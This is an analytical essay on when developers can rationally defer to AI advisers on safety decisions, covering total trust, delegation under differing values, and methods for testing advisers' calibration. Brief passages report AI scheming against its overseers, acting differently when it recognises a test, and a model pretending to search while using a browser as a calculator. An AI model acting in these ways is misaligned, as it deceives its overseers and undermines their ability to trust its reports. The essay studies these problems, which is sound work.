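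### Total trust

When decisions are too numerous or too fast for anyone to combine the AI's opinion with their own each time, a developer has to choose in advance whether to hand them over to an AI. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) works out what this choice requires, and compares deferring to giving someone power of attorney. In the paper's sense, a person values an adviser if, for every possible decision, the person expects the adviser's choice to turn out at least as well as any option the person could choose now.

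Philosophers use the name Reflection for the principle that a person should adopt whatever probabilities an adviser turns out to have, and it fails if the adviser might assign a probability below 1 to its own opinions being the expert ones. Someone who learns that they are the expert ones is then certain of something to which the adviser gives a lower probability, and so can't copy all of its probabilities.

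New Reflection, a popular repair, says to adopt the probabilities that the adviser would have if it also learned what its own probabilities are. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule allows people to defer to an adviser they know to be wrong. Suppose there are two possibilities, a person thinks them equally likely, and the adviser always gives 80% to the false one. If this adviser learned its own probabilities, it could work out the truth, so deferring to it satisfies New Reflection. But every even-odds bet it made on the person's behalf would lose.

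The principle that Dorst and colleagues propose is called total trust. Let X be any uncertain quantity, such as the gain from releasing a model, and let t be any number. A person totally trusts an adviser if

E[X | the adviser expects X to be at least t] ≥ t,

where E is the person's own expectation. On learning only that the adviser's estimate is at least t, the person must also expect at least t. (Applying the condition to −X covers low estimates in the same way.) They prove that a person values an adviser if and only if the person totally trusts it.

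Half of the proof is easy. Suppose total trust fails, so that in the cases where the adviser expects X to be at least t, the person expects X to average less than t. Now suppose the adviser can choose between X and a fixed payment slightly below t. The adviser takes X in exactly those cases, but the person would rather have the payment in them, so the person prefers taking the payment every time to letting the adviser choose. The other half is harder. It uses a bad choice by the adviser to construct a quantity on which the person doesn't trust it.

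Trusting an adviser's probability for every separate claim is not enough. In a counterexample from the same paper, a bet pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three states is actual.

| Whose probabilities | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected payoff of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's | 17% | 56% | 27% | −0.26 |
| The adviser's in state 1 | 45% | 10% | 45% | 6.90 |
| The adviser's in state 2 | 15% | 70% | 15% | 0.30 |
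| The adviser's in state 3 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.60 |

If the person learned that the adviser gave a claim about the states a probability of at least 70%, for example, they would give it at least 70% too, and the same holds for any other claim or probability. Yet the adviser takes the bet in every state, and the person expects to lose by taking it. Similarly, a developer might have good reason to trust an AI's answer to each safety question separately, but still not want it to make a decision whose result depends on several answers at once.

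Calibration can't replace total trust because total trust is about accuracy. Dorst and colleagues prove that totally trusting an adviser is equivalent to expecting the adviser's estimates to be at least as accurate as one's own by any reasonable measure. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) gives the version for a single quantity, where the reasonable measures are the strictly proper scores.

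### Trust with nothing to gain

"At least as well" includes "exactly as well". An adviser that is certain to have the same probabilities as the decision maker therefore meets the condition for total trust automatically, because learning its estimate of any quantity gives the decision maker no new information. This means a developer who knows only the base rate can totally trust the constant adviser. The adviser would make the same decisions as the developer, so deferring to it does no harm but has no benefit.

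Deferring to the constant adviser stops being harmless once the developer has evidence that the adviser lacks, even though the adviser remains perfectly calibrated. A reviewer might be able to sort the models into the same groups as the sorting adviser. For a model in the safer group, the constant adviser gives a 10% chance of a flaw, and total trust would require the reviewer to put the chance at 10% or more. The reviewer rightly still puts it at 2%. Deferring would mean pausing the 800 safer models as well as the 200 riskier ones, which would raise the total loss from 520 to 1,000 units.

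Whether it is rational to defer to an AI depends on what the decision maker knows at the time. Before opening any files, the same reviewer would have given every model 10% and lost nothing by deferring. Deferring could be reasonable this year and a mistake next year if the developer's staff find a better test in the meantime, even if the AI stays the same.

### Trust on one subject

Most experts deserve deference only within their field. *Local Trust*, a follow-up to the paper by Dorst and colleagues, applies the condition to a single subject and finds that people can trust a forecaster's decisions without adopting her probabilities. Alice, a weather forecaster, always gives 0%, 25%, 75% or 100% as the chance of rain. She is slightly overconfident, so someone who hears 75% from her puts the chance at only 70%, but would still let her decide any bet on rain.

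Deferring to a miscalibrated forecaster can be rational if her other forecasts are good enough to make up for the error. Suppose it rains on only 70% of the days when Alice forecasts a 75% chance of rain. She also forecasts 100% once for every five times she forecasts 75%, and is always right when she does. If a bet on rain is worth accepting only when the chance of rain is above 72%, Alice accepts it at both forecasts. For each dollar at stake, she loses an average of 2 cents on each of the five 75% days and gains 28 cents on the 100% day, for an average net gain of 18 cents over the six days. Her client, who started at 40%, would have declined all six bets and gained nothing.

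The client would do better still by asking Alice for her forecast, treating her 75% as 70%, and making the decision themselves. Letting her decide is better than ignoring her, but it doesn't use what the client knows about her calibration.

### Different values and wider reach

So far we have assumed that the adviser wants what the decision maker wants. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. It considers a person who is uncertain about an AI's accuracy, values and reach (the range of decisions and options it has access to). The paper describes accuracy in words as how well calibrated the AI's beliefs are, but its mathematics requires much more than calibration because it starts from the theorem on total trust.

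Universal delegation means being willing to hand over any decision. This requires total trust if the AI shares the person's values and faces the same decisions, and near-perfect alignment if its values may differ. Near-perfect alignment means that whenever the person, knowing what the AI believes and wants, prefers one option to another, the AI prefers it too. The proof is that if the AI would rank two options the wrong way round in even one situation, one can construct a decision in which the options differ only in that situation. The AI then picks the worse option, and the person loses by delegating. The theorem assumes that such decisions can arise and that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and values.

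Context-specific delegation requires much less, because it covers only some kinds of decision or accepts some bad choices if the average is good. In one example, a person who thinks rain is 50% likely will be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at an unknown price between 0 and 1. An AI will give either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. The person thinks the AI is so underconfident that it will certainly rain if the AI says 60% and certainly stay dry if it says 40%.

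Delegating this bet to the AI is never worse than deciding without its forecast. The AI and a person without the forecast would both buy at any price below 0.4, and neither would buy above 0.6. Between those prices, the AI buys exactly when it is going to rain. But delegating can be worse than hearing the forecast and then deciding. A person who heard a forecast of 60% would know it was going to rain and would buy at a price of 0.9, making a certain profit of 0.1 that the AI would miss.

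Similarly, a developer who knows only the base rate can safely let the hedging adviser decide about releases, but has to learn what its numbers mean to make full use of them.

Differences in values matter less than one might expect when the range of decisions is narrow. Suppose an AI has the sorting adviser's information and makes the release decisions itself. The developer considers a flawed release 20 times as bad as a pause, but the AI uses a different ratio. The AI will still release the 800 safer models and pause the others as long as its ratio is between about 2.4 and 50. If its ratio were only 2, it would release everything and lose 2,000 units by the developer's reckoning. An AI with a ratio of 40 would make the same decisions as the developer on these 1,000 models, but it would pause a model with a 4% chance of a flaw, which the developer would release.

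Herrmann and colleagues use a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely, to illustrate the tradeoff between information and values. Alice would open it, for an average gain of 2. Before choosing, Bob learns one of the two numbers that the box doesn't contain. If he shared Alice's values, his choices would earn her 2.33 on average. But Bob's own payoff from opening is either 4 more than Alice's or 3 less, with equal probability. He therefore sometimes opens the box when leaving it shut would be better for Alice, or leaves it shut when he should open it for her. Her average falls to 1.92, slightly less than she would get by deciding herself.

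With a different box, Bob is worth having despite his different values. It contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars, so Alice would never open it. Bob again rules out one value, and he cares less than proportionally about large sums, so he opens the box in some cases where Alice, with the same information, would not. His choices still earn her about $23 on average. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that she should delegate even if he takes $50, which their calculation charges only when he opens the box. That seems too generous to Bob. He opens the box half of the time, so his fee averages $25, a little more than he earns her. (Their score favours Bob because it also penalises Alice for the gains she misses by never opening the box.)

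Delegating to an AI that is no better informed can still be rational if the AI has options the human lacks. In another example, Alice has access to three boxes, and Bob has access to the same three and two others that never contain a loss. They reason identically, but the average gain is 0.67 for Alice's boxes and 1.9 for Bob's. Having more options can also do harm. An AI acting for a developer might enter high-stakes automated negotiations that no human would have started, where even the best available choice might be bad.

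A person can also learn whether to delegate by sometimes deciding alone, sometimes delegating, and comparing the results. Herrmann and colleagues report that a standard learning algorithm settled on the better choice in simple simulations. They add that this method helps less as the stakes rise, and a developer can't learn from repeated catastrophes.

### Deferring on AI safety

The case for handing AI safety itself to AIs depends on much more than calibration. In his February 2026 essay on deference for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt sets two broad requirements. The AIs must not be scheming, meaning secretly working against the people who rely on them. They must also be aligned and effective at the main tasks, which are aligning their successors, buying time for that work and making good strategic decisions. Greenblatt mostly treats scheming as a separate problem and concentrates on the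 second requirement.

Greenblatt wants the AIs to be good at forecasting, "(superhumanly?) calibrated across many domains", open-minded and free of motivated reasoning. Developers could train an AI to respond by the right amount to evidence in many fields, which might remove biases that people never lose. But he also wants good judgment where feedback is poor or absent, including in strategy under great uncertainty and in research that is close to philosophy. An AI's forecasting record is little evidence of how good its judgment is there.

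Greenblatt's target is the level of the best human experts. The first AIs need not be perfect, because they could work on making themselves and their successors more aligned and wiser. He is fairly confident that this process would sustain itself from some starting level, though he says it is unclear how hard that level is to reach. He tentatively estimates that, given a good start, the AIs would have a more than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks, even with only about a month's lead over other dangers.

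Greenblatt thinks that AIs with judgment comparable to that of Rohin Shah, Jared Kaplan, Daniel Kokotajlo or Nate Soares would probably be good enough to defer to, even though these four disagree a great deal about AI safety. He mostly rejects the objection that such profound disagreement among human experts shows expert-level judgment can't be enough to find the right answer. Experiments could settle many of the disagreements, and AIs would supply enough labour to pursue several strategies at once. Mistakes of judgment might make the work five times slower without ruining it. Human researchers doing the same work would disagree just as much, so the objection doesn't favour leaving the work to them. Greenblatt accepts that the risk might still be high in absolute terms.

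This reply is reasonable for research, where a wrong idea usually wastes time, but weaker for irreversible decisions. Greenblatt suggests combining AIs with different ways of thinking. When the threshold is low, though, the result depends heavily on the weight given to the highest estimate. If nine advisers put the chance of a flaw at 2% and a tenth puts it at 42%, the plain average is 6%, and the developer pauses. If the developer halves the tenth adviser's weight, the average is about 4%, and it releases the model. The choice of weights is as hard to check as the answer to the original question.

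Greenblatt's standard for full deference is that deferring should seem better than the available alternatives. This is lower than the near-perfect alignment that Herrmann and colleagues found necessary for universal delegation, which full deference may resemble. The AIs may make some decisions badly as long as they do better overall. If rivals are close behind, the alternative may be rushed human decisions. In the worked example, a developer with no time to review anything would lose 1,000 units by pausing everything, so it would be right to defer to an AI that loses 900. With enough time, the developer's own reviewers could reduce the loss to 520. Greenblatt says that deferring in a rush poses huge risks and that buying more time would be much better.

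He also describes partial deference, in which humans might keep the strategic decisions until AIs are good enough at them. This fits the theory well, because trust on one subject is much easier to justify than trust on all subjects. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, has a similarly limited aim, according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* He hopes to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and "that we trust more than ourselves" to do it well, which is close to total trust on a single subject.

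### Judgments that are hard to check

Total trust depends on what people believe about an adviser, and they need grounds for those beliefs. For weather forecasts, the grounds are a long record of outcomes. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* expresses the most optimism about the parts of alignment research that people can evaluate by experiment or with formal methods such as mathematical proof. It proposes using a great deal of that work to help automate the rest safely. The rest includes many of the judgments that a developer would most like to hand over to an AI.

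*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the goal of automated alignment research as an overall safety assessment that is calibrated and shows low risk. Measuring a very advanced AI's alignment directly would mean deploying it where it could do serious harm and seeing what it does, so researchers have to measure substitutes such as honesty. The paper calls judging how well these substitutes stand in for alignment a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task". Such tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment of them is systematically flawed.

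UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, explains in a summary of this work why the problem is likely to be worse when AIs do the research. Training and selection remove the mistakes that human reviewers notice, so the remaining ones are concentrated where reviewers are least likely to look. The mistakes may not resemble human ones, and humans may be unable to evaluate some of the arguments. AIs with the same weights and training data may also make the same mistakes as each other.

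An assessment can be overconfident even when each finding behind it is correct, if the findings could all fail together, as the four claims that support Anthropic's risk rating could. If an AI gives five reasons to think a system is safe, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five are wrong is 0.03% if they fail independently but could be as high as 20% if they share one assumption. The developer couldn't learn which figure to use by checking the reasons one at a time.

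A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* asks how people who can't tell good arguments about alignment from bad ones could come to be justified in trusting an AI's verdict on them. The commenter imagines that in 2020 the funding organisation Open Philanthropy had wanted an AI to say honestly whether the organisation's expectations about when advanced AI would arrive were groundless. If Open Philanthropy could train the AI only on its own writings, it is hard to see where such an answer would come from. The AI might be calibrated on every question that its trainers could check and still share their mistakes on the rest.

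Deciding when to defer to an AI is difficult partly because safety judgments involve discretion. People can check an AI's answers against known cases when it tests whether a model breaks a stated rule, but not when it decides what should count as misalignment in a situation nobody foresaw. People accept this kind of judgment from officials and scientists partly because others can challenge them and hold them responsible. For an AI, the nearest equivalents may be that it treats unusual cases in a stable and predictable way, and that people can find and correct its mistakes. Tests can provide some evidence of both, but only for the cases they cover, and the evidence is weaker if the AI behaves differently when it recognises a test.

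This objection is strong against handing over everything at once, but weaker against delegating in a limited area where people can still overrule the AI, since human institutions also rely on judgment that nobody can fully verify.

### Whether miscalibration is the main problem

Better calibration might do little to improve safety decisions. If everyone who builds AI became less confident in all their forecasts, they would still hold the same views about how future systems will behave, and the most serious mistakes may be in those views. For example, a developer that plans to wait for clear signs of danger might be suitably modest about every forecast it makes and still be wrong to expect such signs in time.

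Making every forecast less confident would affect the developer's decisions when the threshold is low, but it might make them worse. Suppose someone halves the log odds of every forecast, which moves all of them towards 50%. The sorting adviser's 2% becomes 12.5%, so the developer pauses everything and loses 1,000 units instead of 520. The overconfident adviser's 1% becomes 9%, so the developer again pauses everything, but here the loss falls from 1,480 to 1,000. The adjustment helps only when the adviser was overconfident, and it doesn't help the developer tell flawed models from sound ones in either case.

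A capable AI might also learn from experience that it is overconfident and correct this without help. That is plausible for questions whose answers it can check every day, such as whether its code will run. It is much less plausible for whether an alignment method will still work in a far stronger model, because the AI might have no earlier results to learn from and the first clear result might be a disaster.

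## Testing an AI adviser on safety questions

With so few past results to check against, an AI can't correct its own overconfidence, and other people have trouble testing it.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose an adviser states 5% for n models, and 5% of such models really do have a flaw. Chance will still move the observed frequency away from 5%. In about 95% of samples it will stay within

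1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / n)

of the true figure. Bringing this margin down to 2.5 percentage points takes about 290 models, all with the same forecast and a known outcome. A developer that reviewed ten models a year would need 29 years.

Even then, the range from 2.5% to 7.5% would span the 5% threshold in the worked example, but small errors near the threshold add little to the expected loss. Releasing a model with a 7.5% chance of a flaw loses 1.5 units on average, only 0.5 more than a pause. Larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. If an adviser gives each of 50 models a 1% chance of a flaw and four turn out to have one, the forecasts are almost certainly too low, since a true rate of 1% would produce four or more flawed models only about 0.2% of the time.

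A record with no failures puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If failures happen at rate r, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. It therefore takes about 3,000 cases without a failure to support a claim that the rate is below 0.1%, and about 60,000 for 0.005%.

Measuring resolution also takes a long record. The sorting adviser's Brier score is better than the constant adviser's by 0.0256, but the difference varies so much from case to case that the margin of error shrinks to the size of the advantage only after about 130 reviews, or more for a weaker adviser.

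All these figures assume independent cases, but models from one developer share training methods and data, so their outcomes may be correlated. If 290 reviews cover 29 families of ten related models, and outcomes within a family have a correlation of 0.3, the reviews are equivalent to only about 78 independent ones (290/(1 + 9 × 0.3)). The margin of error around an estimate of 5% then grows from 2.5 percentage points to 4.8.

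Some safety questions are about how often a model misbehaves in use, so they come with many cases. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI has tried on its own models. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write one instead. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release. From about 700,000 samples of one model's actual use, they could expect to detect any new type of misbehaviour with a frequency of at least 0.003%. This limit is about seven times higher than the 3/n rule would give, because they required at least ten examples of each type and allowed for up to ten unknown types.

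A system can pass a large number of tests and still fail disastrously in rare cases. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that developers may test a system on thousands or millions of inputs, while users may give it billions. A million tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about three in a million, but a rate of three in a million would still produce 3,000 failures in a billion uses. The conversations a developer samples from one model are also evidence about only one release decision, no matter how many there are.

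### Missing outcomes after a pause

The worked example has so far assumed that somebody eventually learns the truth about every model. In practice, if a developer pauses a release and finds nothing, nobody learns whether releasing would have gone wrong. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors give only selected patients the further examination that would settle the diagnosis.

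Suppose the developer follows the sorting adviser, releasing the 800 models rated 2% and pausing the 200 rated 42%. All the flaws in the released models become known, but the developer finds half of the 84 flaws in the paused models. The adviser's record then depends on how an evaluator counts the paused models.

| Treatment of paused models | Apparent frequency at 42% | Apparent calibration error | Apparent resolution |
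|---|---|---|---|
| Truth known for all | 42% | 0 | 0.0256 |
| Left out | None | 0 | 0 |
| Sound unless a flaw was found | 21% | 0.0088 | 0.0058 |
| Counted only if a flaw was found | 100% | 0.0168 | 0.0455 |

Leaving out the paused models makes the sorting adviser look like a constant adviser that always states 2%. Counting them as sound unless proven otherwise makes the adviser's warnings look exaggerated, while counting only the confirmed flaws makes the warnings look too mild. Depending on the method, the adviser's measured resolution ranges from zero to nearly twice the true value.

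False alarms are the hardest mistakes to see. The developer pauses 200 models on the sorting adviser's advice, and 116 of them are sound, but the record shows none of these as errors. If the adviser had stated 90% instead of 42% for those 200 models, the record of released models would be the same. Adviser E from the earlier comparison, which states 1% for 400 models and 16% for 600, saves the developer 320 units, compared with 480 for the sorting adviser, because E pauses hundreds more sound models. An evaluator who looked only at releases would still prefer E, because only 1% of the models released on its advice have a flaw, compared with 2% for the sorting adviser.

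Missing outcomes also distort comparisons between an AI and human reviewers. *Embryo selection with artificial intelligence* simulates two models that rank embryos equally well, each with an AUROC of 0.76. When the evaluation covered only embryos selected by the first model, that model's AUROC fell to 0.59. The second model's fell only to 0.74 if the two models' scores correlated at 0.25, and to 0.66 if they correlated at 0.75. The second model looked better only because the first had chosen the cases. Similarly, if a developer compared an AI adviser with human reviewers using only the AI models those reviewers had released, the adviser would tend to look better even if the two were equally good.

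A randomised trial can get around part of the problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues in which people make every decision but receive AI advice on a random half of the cases. On average, both halves contain the same share of sound cases. If the reviewers with advice release 784 more sound models per thousand than the reviewers without it, they must also have paused 784 fewer. The trial therefore measures the difference in false alarms without identifying which pauses were false alarms. In the worked example, it also measures the difference in total loss, because the developer can count its pauses and its flawed releases.

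The method assumes that one decision doesn't affect the outcome of another. This is doubtful for AI models, because a developer that finds a flaw in one release will try to fix it in the next. The trial would also need far more releases than any developer makes.

An AI that only records its opinion while people decide is harder to judge. D'Amour met this problem as a graduate student, when he advised a company that made small loans. When an officer approved a loan that the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed which of them was right, but when the officer refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record. Suppose the reviewers in the worked example pause everything and the sorting adviser would have released 800 models. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of those 800 could be flawed, so the loss from following the adviser could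 be anything from 200 to 16,200 units.

A lender could approve a few risky loans at random to learn what happens. A developer that did the same with risky models would lose a lot, even leaving aside catastrophes. Releasing a model that has a 42% chance of a flaw loses 8.4 units on average, while pausing loses 1. Checking the 42% to within 10 points would take about 94 such releases and lose about 700 more units than pausing, which exceeds the 480 that the sorting adviser saves over all 1,000 reviews.

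Experts could instead estimate what would have happened. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients whose treatment decisions left no observed recovery outcome. It scores cases whose outcomes are certain in the usual way and uses expert estimates for the rest. A developer could ask a panel of experts for similar estimates about each paused model, but the score would then measure how closely the adviser agrees with the panel, so an adviser that shared the panel's mistakes would score well.

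### Testing on past questions

Evaluators can collect hundreds of cases quickly by backtesting, which means asking a model to forecast past events as if they had not happened yet. Paleka and colleagues found several ways the answers leak into such tests.

A backtest can leak answers through its choice of questions. One set of questions, all settled by January 2024, asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a "yes" could have settled that question so early, so a forecaster that knew how the set was made could answer it without knowing anything about Sudan. At least 3.8% of that set, and at least 10% of another, could be answered this way. A backtest on AI safety would have an extreme version of this flaw, because any catastrophe bad enough to end the testing of AI systems is missing from the record. An adviser that always ruled out such a catastrophe would get a perfect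 score.

Questions written from old news reports give the answer away more often than questions written in advance, because the news mostly covers things that happened. One such question asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask it beforehand, so the answer is probably yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on questions of this type and gave it no other information. It got over 80% of the yes/no questions right, where guessing would get 50%. On questions written in advance, from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it got only 55% and 59%.

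Search engines leak answers too, even when the evaluator restricts them to pages from before the forecast date. For *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran date-restricted Google searches on 393 settled questions. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained later information that strongly suggested the answer, and for 41%, at least one page stated the answer outright. Some pages had changed since their listed date. Others were old articles shown beside links to recent news, such as a 2016 article next to a headline about a North Korean missile launch in 2023.

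The effect on scores was large. On 93 questions for which the search had turned up the answer, a model that saw only clean pages had a Brier score of 0.24, no better than without any search and barely better than always answering 50%. With only the pages that strongly suggested or stated the answer, its score was 0.11. (The average effect over all questions would be smaller.)

A calibration check would not catch an adviser that uses leaked answers. Suppose a leak reveals the truth in 41% of the release reviews. The constant adviser would then state 0% or 100% in those reviews and 10% in the others, and it would still be perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score would be 0.053, better than the 0.064 that the sorting adviser gets without a leak.

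Better filters reduce leaks of later information. *OracleProto* (2026) audited 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found leaks in 1.37% of them. In the audit by El Lahib and colleagues, a third of the pages contained later information, though the definitions differ slightly. Even a low rate per page can affect many questions. If each question came with 20 results and leaks were independent, about 24% of questions would have at least one leak, though many of those leaks would be irrelevant to the answer.

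The model's training data can also contain the answers. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model's official knowledge cutoff is only a guideline, and that the safe choice is to use events from after its release. But developers now release models soon after the cutoff and replace them quickly, so few questions about events after a model's release can be answered while the model is still current. Backtests on past AI releases would be particularly weak, because a current model's training data probably includes reports of the problems that users found in earlier models.

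Paleka and colleagues have not proved that correcting these flaws would lower the published scores of AI forecasters. Live contests such as those on Metaculus avoid most of the flaws, but few contest questions resemble a judgment about a hidden defect.

### Forecasts of experiments about to be run

If an AI adviser is tested on experiments that nobody has run yet, it can't have seen the results in training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose changes to machine learning programs, then asked five models to predict how each change would affect the program's score. They analysed 269 changes on eight tasks. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes, and its predictions accounted for 49% of the variation in the results.

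Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimated the size of large changes. When they fitted a line to predicted changes against actual ones, Opus 5.5 had a slope of 0.61, where 1 would mean that the predictions matched the actual sizes. But no forecaster can predict the part of a result that is due to chance, and even a perfectly calibrated one that accounted for 49% of the variation, as Opus 5.5 did, would have a slope of only 0.49. The figures imply that the actual changes were on average about 0.8 times as large as Opus 5.5 predicted (0.49/0.61), so it slightly overestimated their size.

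Skill varied greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 accounted for 94% of the variation on one task and 39% on another, and GPT-6 Astra ranged from 81% to 2%. If resolution can change this much between two ordinary machine learning tasks, a good result on experiments is weak evidence of good resolution on a question that no experiment can settle. A modest correction for boldness might carry over more easily, consistent with the earlier finding that calibration transfers between fields better than discrimination does.

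Some experiments are much closer to safety decisions. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI can predict whether training a given model on a given set of examples will make a particular fault, such as deception or flattery, significantly more common. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions. Leading AI models did poorly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. When an AI inspected the examples and a simple statistical model combined its ratings with base rates, the AUROC was 0.801. This combined system had a Brier score of 0.134, compared with about 0.17 for always predicting the 22% base rate.

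The result is encouraging because the system was trained only on weaker models and other sets of examples, yet some of its resolution carried over to stronger models. But the faults were of the same 16 types as in its training, so it is unknown whether the system would recognise a new type. The test also used multiple-choice questions instead of observing the models' real behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same ratings and base rates, had an AUROC of 0.785 but a Brier score of 0.206, worse than always predicting the base rate. Its main weakness was poor calibration, which is easier to fix than poor resolution.

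Williams and colleagues tested forecasts of how often models would misbehave after release. Over 60 pairs of a model and a type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some types of misbehaviour are always more common than others, and earlier figures would show which. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They did better for the types whose rates changed by at least half, beating that assumption in 8 of 11 cases. The worst forecast was for using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, with a predicted rate of 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and an actual rate of 35.2.

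These outcomes exist only because OpenAI released the models. If a forecast had been alarming enough to stop a release, nobody could have checked whether the forecast was right.

### Unpublished research and fields with known answers

Unpublished findings can be used to test an AI on answers it has not read. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) examines whether language models can predict which of two research ideas will work better, and includes a test on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had already tried. Such collections are small. If these ideas gave 35 independent comparisons, a system would have to get at least 24 right before luck became an unlikely explanation.

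In his Redwood Research essay on deference, Greenblatt proposes testing an AI on unpublished work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. He thinks this work may resemble the research that is hardest to check. An AI that reproduced or improved on the researchers' conclusions would show some ability to do such work. But where no experiment has settled a conclusion, a match shows only that the AI reasons as those researchers do. Their work could test resolution on questions they later answered decisively, such as which approaches failed, but it would contain too few such questions to test calibration.

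Other fields offer far more cases. Greenblatt suggests taking a well-understood subject, such as string theory, and testing whether an AI can make progress in it from an early stage. The AI must not already know the answers, so the developer might have to remove them from its training data or train a new model on older texts. He expects such analogies to allow the most thorough tests, though they would take a lot of work to set up and would show less about strategic judgment.

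A large set of questions with known answers gives the most precise measure of calibration and is the only practical way to check forecasts of 1% or less. Resolution measured on these questions applies only to the field they cover. For example, an AI may know which physics experiments tend to mislead but not which alignment methods do.

Greenblatt also describes a way to test whether skill carries over. Developers could train an AI on tasks that are easy to check, test it on tasks that are progressively harder to check, and measure how much its performance drops. Suppose its AUROC is 0.86 on questions that take an hour to check, 0.78 on those that take a day and 0.70 on those that take a month. If the trend continued, its AUROC would be 0.54 two steps later, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Greenblatt doesn't expect real results to be this tidy, and any extrapolation to questions that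 nobody can check is partly a guess, though one based on several measurements. The same tests could track calibration.

### Trial periods on real work

The most direct test is to have the AI do the job under supervision. Greenblatt estimates that this trial could last a fifth as long as the period the AI would later work without close supervision. An AI that worked 50 times as fast as a person could complete several years of human work during the trial. The developer could start with low-stakes tasks and gradually expand the AI's role.

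Testing an AI on real work also makes it harder for the AI to notice the test. Williams and colleagues had a model sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled about 99–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5% of the real conversations. An adviser that behaves differently when tested would therefore easily recognise most tests. A trial on real work still can't rule out deliberate deception, which Greenblatt treats as a separate problem.

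A trial measures resolution on questions the developer faces, so its results need less extrapolation than those of any other substitute. But it can measure this only on questions that are answered during the trial, such as whether a test will find a problem next week. The main obstacle is checking the adviser's answers to the other questions. Greenblatt notes that people might need many months or years to verify a project equivalent to several years of work on a subject where ideas matter more than experiments. The trial also can't include the most dangerous decisions, such as training a much more powerful model, and an adviser that is well calibrated about next week's results could still be badly wrong about those decisions.

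### A report card for an adviser

A short report card could cover what a developer needs to know, which no single score does. The table shows one for the worked example and assumes that every outcome is known and forecasts are taken at face value. It includes human reviewers who rate 700 models at 4% and 300 at 24%, correctly in both cases. As in the earlier comparison of advisers, a flawed release always loses 20 units, and the loss from a pause varies with the threshold.

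| Adviser | Forecast nearest 5%, and observed frequency | Resolution | Loss at 2% threshold | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Decisions changed at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10%, 10% | 0 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0% |
| Human reviewers | 4%, 4% | 0.0084 | 400 | 860 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Sorting | 2%, 2% | 0.0256 | 400 | 520 | 1,520 | 80% |
| Hedging | 8%, 2% | 0.0256 | 400 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 0% |
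| Overconfident | 1%, 8% | 0.0016 | 1,360 | 1,480 | 2,000 | 80% |

Calibration matters most for forecasts near the threshold, where a wrong number can reverse a decision. The entry should include the number of resolved cases, because a clean record can be weak evidence when there are few cases. If an adviser rated 40 models at 2% and none of them had a flaw, the developer could rule out only flaw rates above about 7%, so pausing might still have been the better choice.

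An adviser's resolution should be compared with two baselines. The base rate shows whether its predictions are informative, and the human reviewers show whether they are more informative than those of the people it might replace. Even a naive baseline can be hard to beat. *TasteVal* (2026) asks AI models to predict the scores of experiments and compares them with two simple rules, repeating the latest score and repeating the best score so far. The second rule has a smaller average error, so using only the first would make the models look better than they should. The human baseline also has to include cases that the reviewers would have paused, because leaving these out makes the reviewers look worse than they are.

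The card should list losses at every threshold that the people responsible for the decision consider reasonable. In the table, the sorting adviser is clearly the best at 5% and 30% but no better than the base rate at 2%. The hedging adviser doesn't reduce losses at any of the three thresholds, but it has the same resolution as the sorting adviser, so the developer should try recalibrating it before giving up on it. If outcomes are missing after pauses, the card should give the range of possible losses instead of a single figure.

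To measure how often advice changes decisions, the developer has to record its planned decision before it sees the forecast. The table compares each adviser with pausing everything, but a developer with its own reviewers should compare the advice with their decisions. The share of decisions changed is useful only alongside the losses, since the sorting and overconfident advisers both change 80% of decisions and only one of them helps. The card should also separate planned releases that became pauses from planned pauses that became releases, because the outcomes of the first group will mostly stay unknown. Advice that changes only a small share of decisions can still be useful when the stakes are high. If a flawed release were 1,000 times as bad as a pause, preventing one flawed release would make up for 999 needless pauses.
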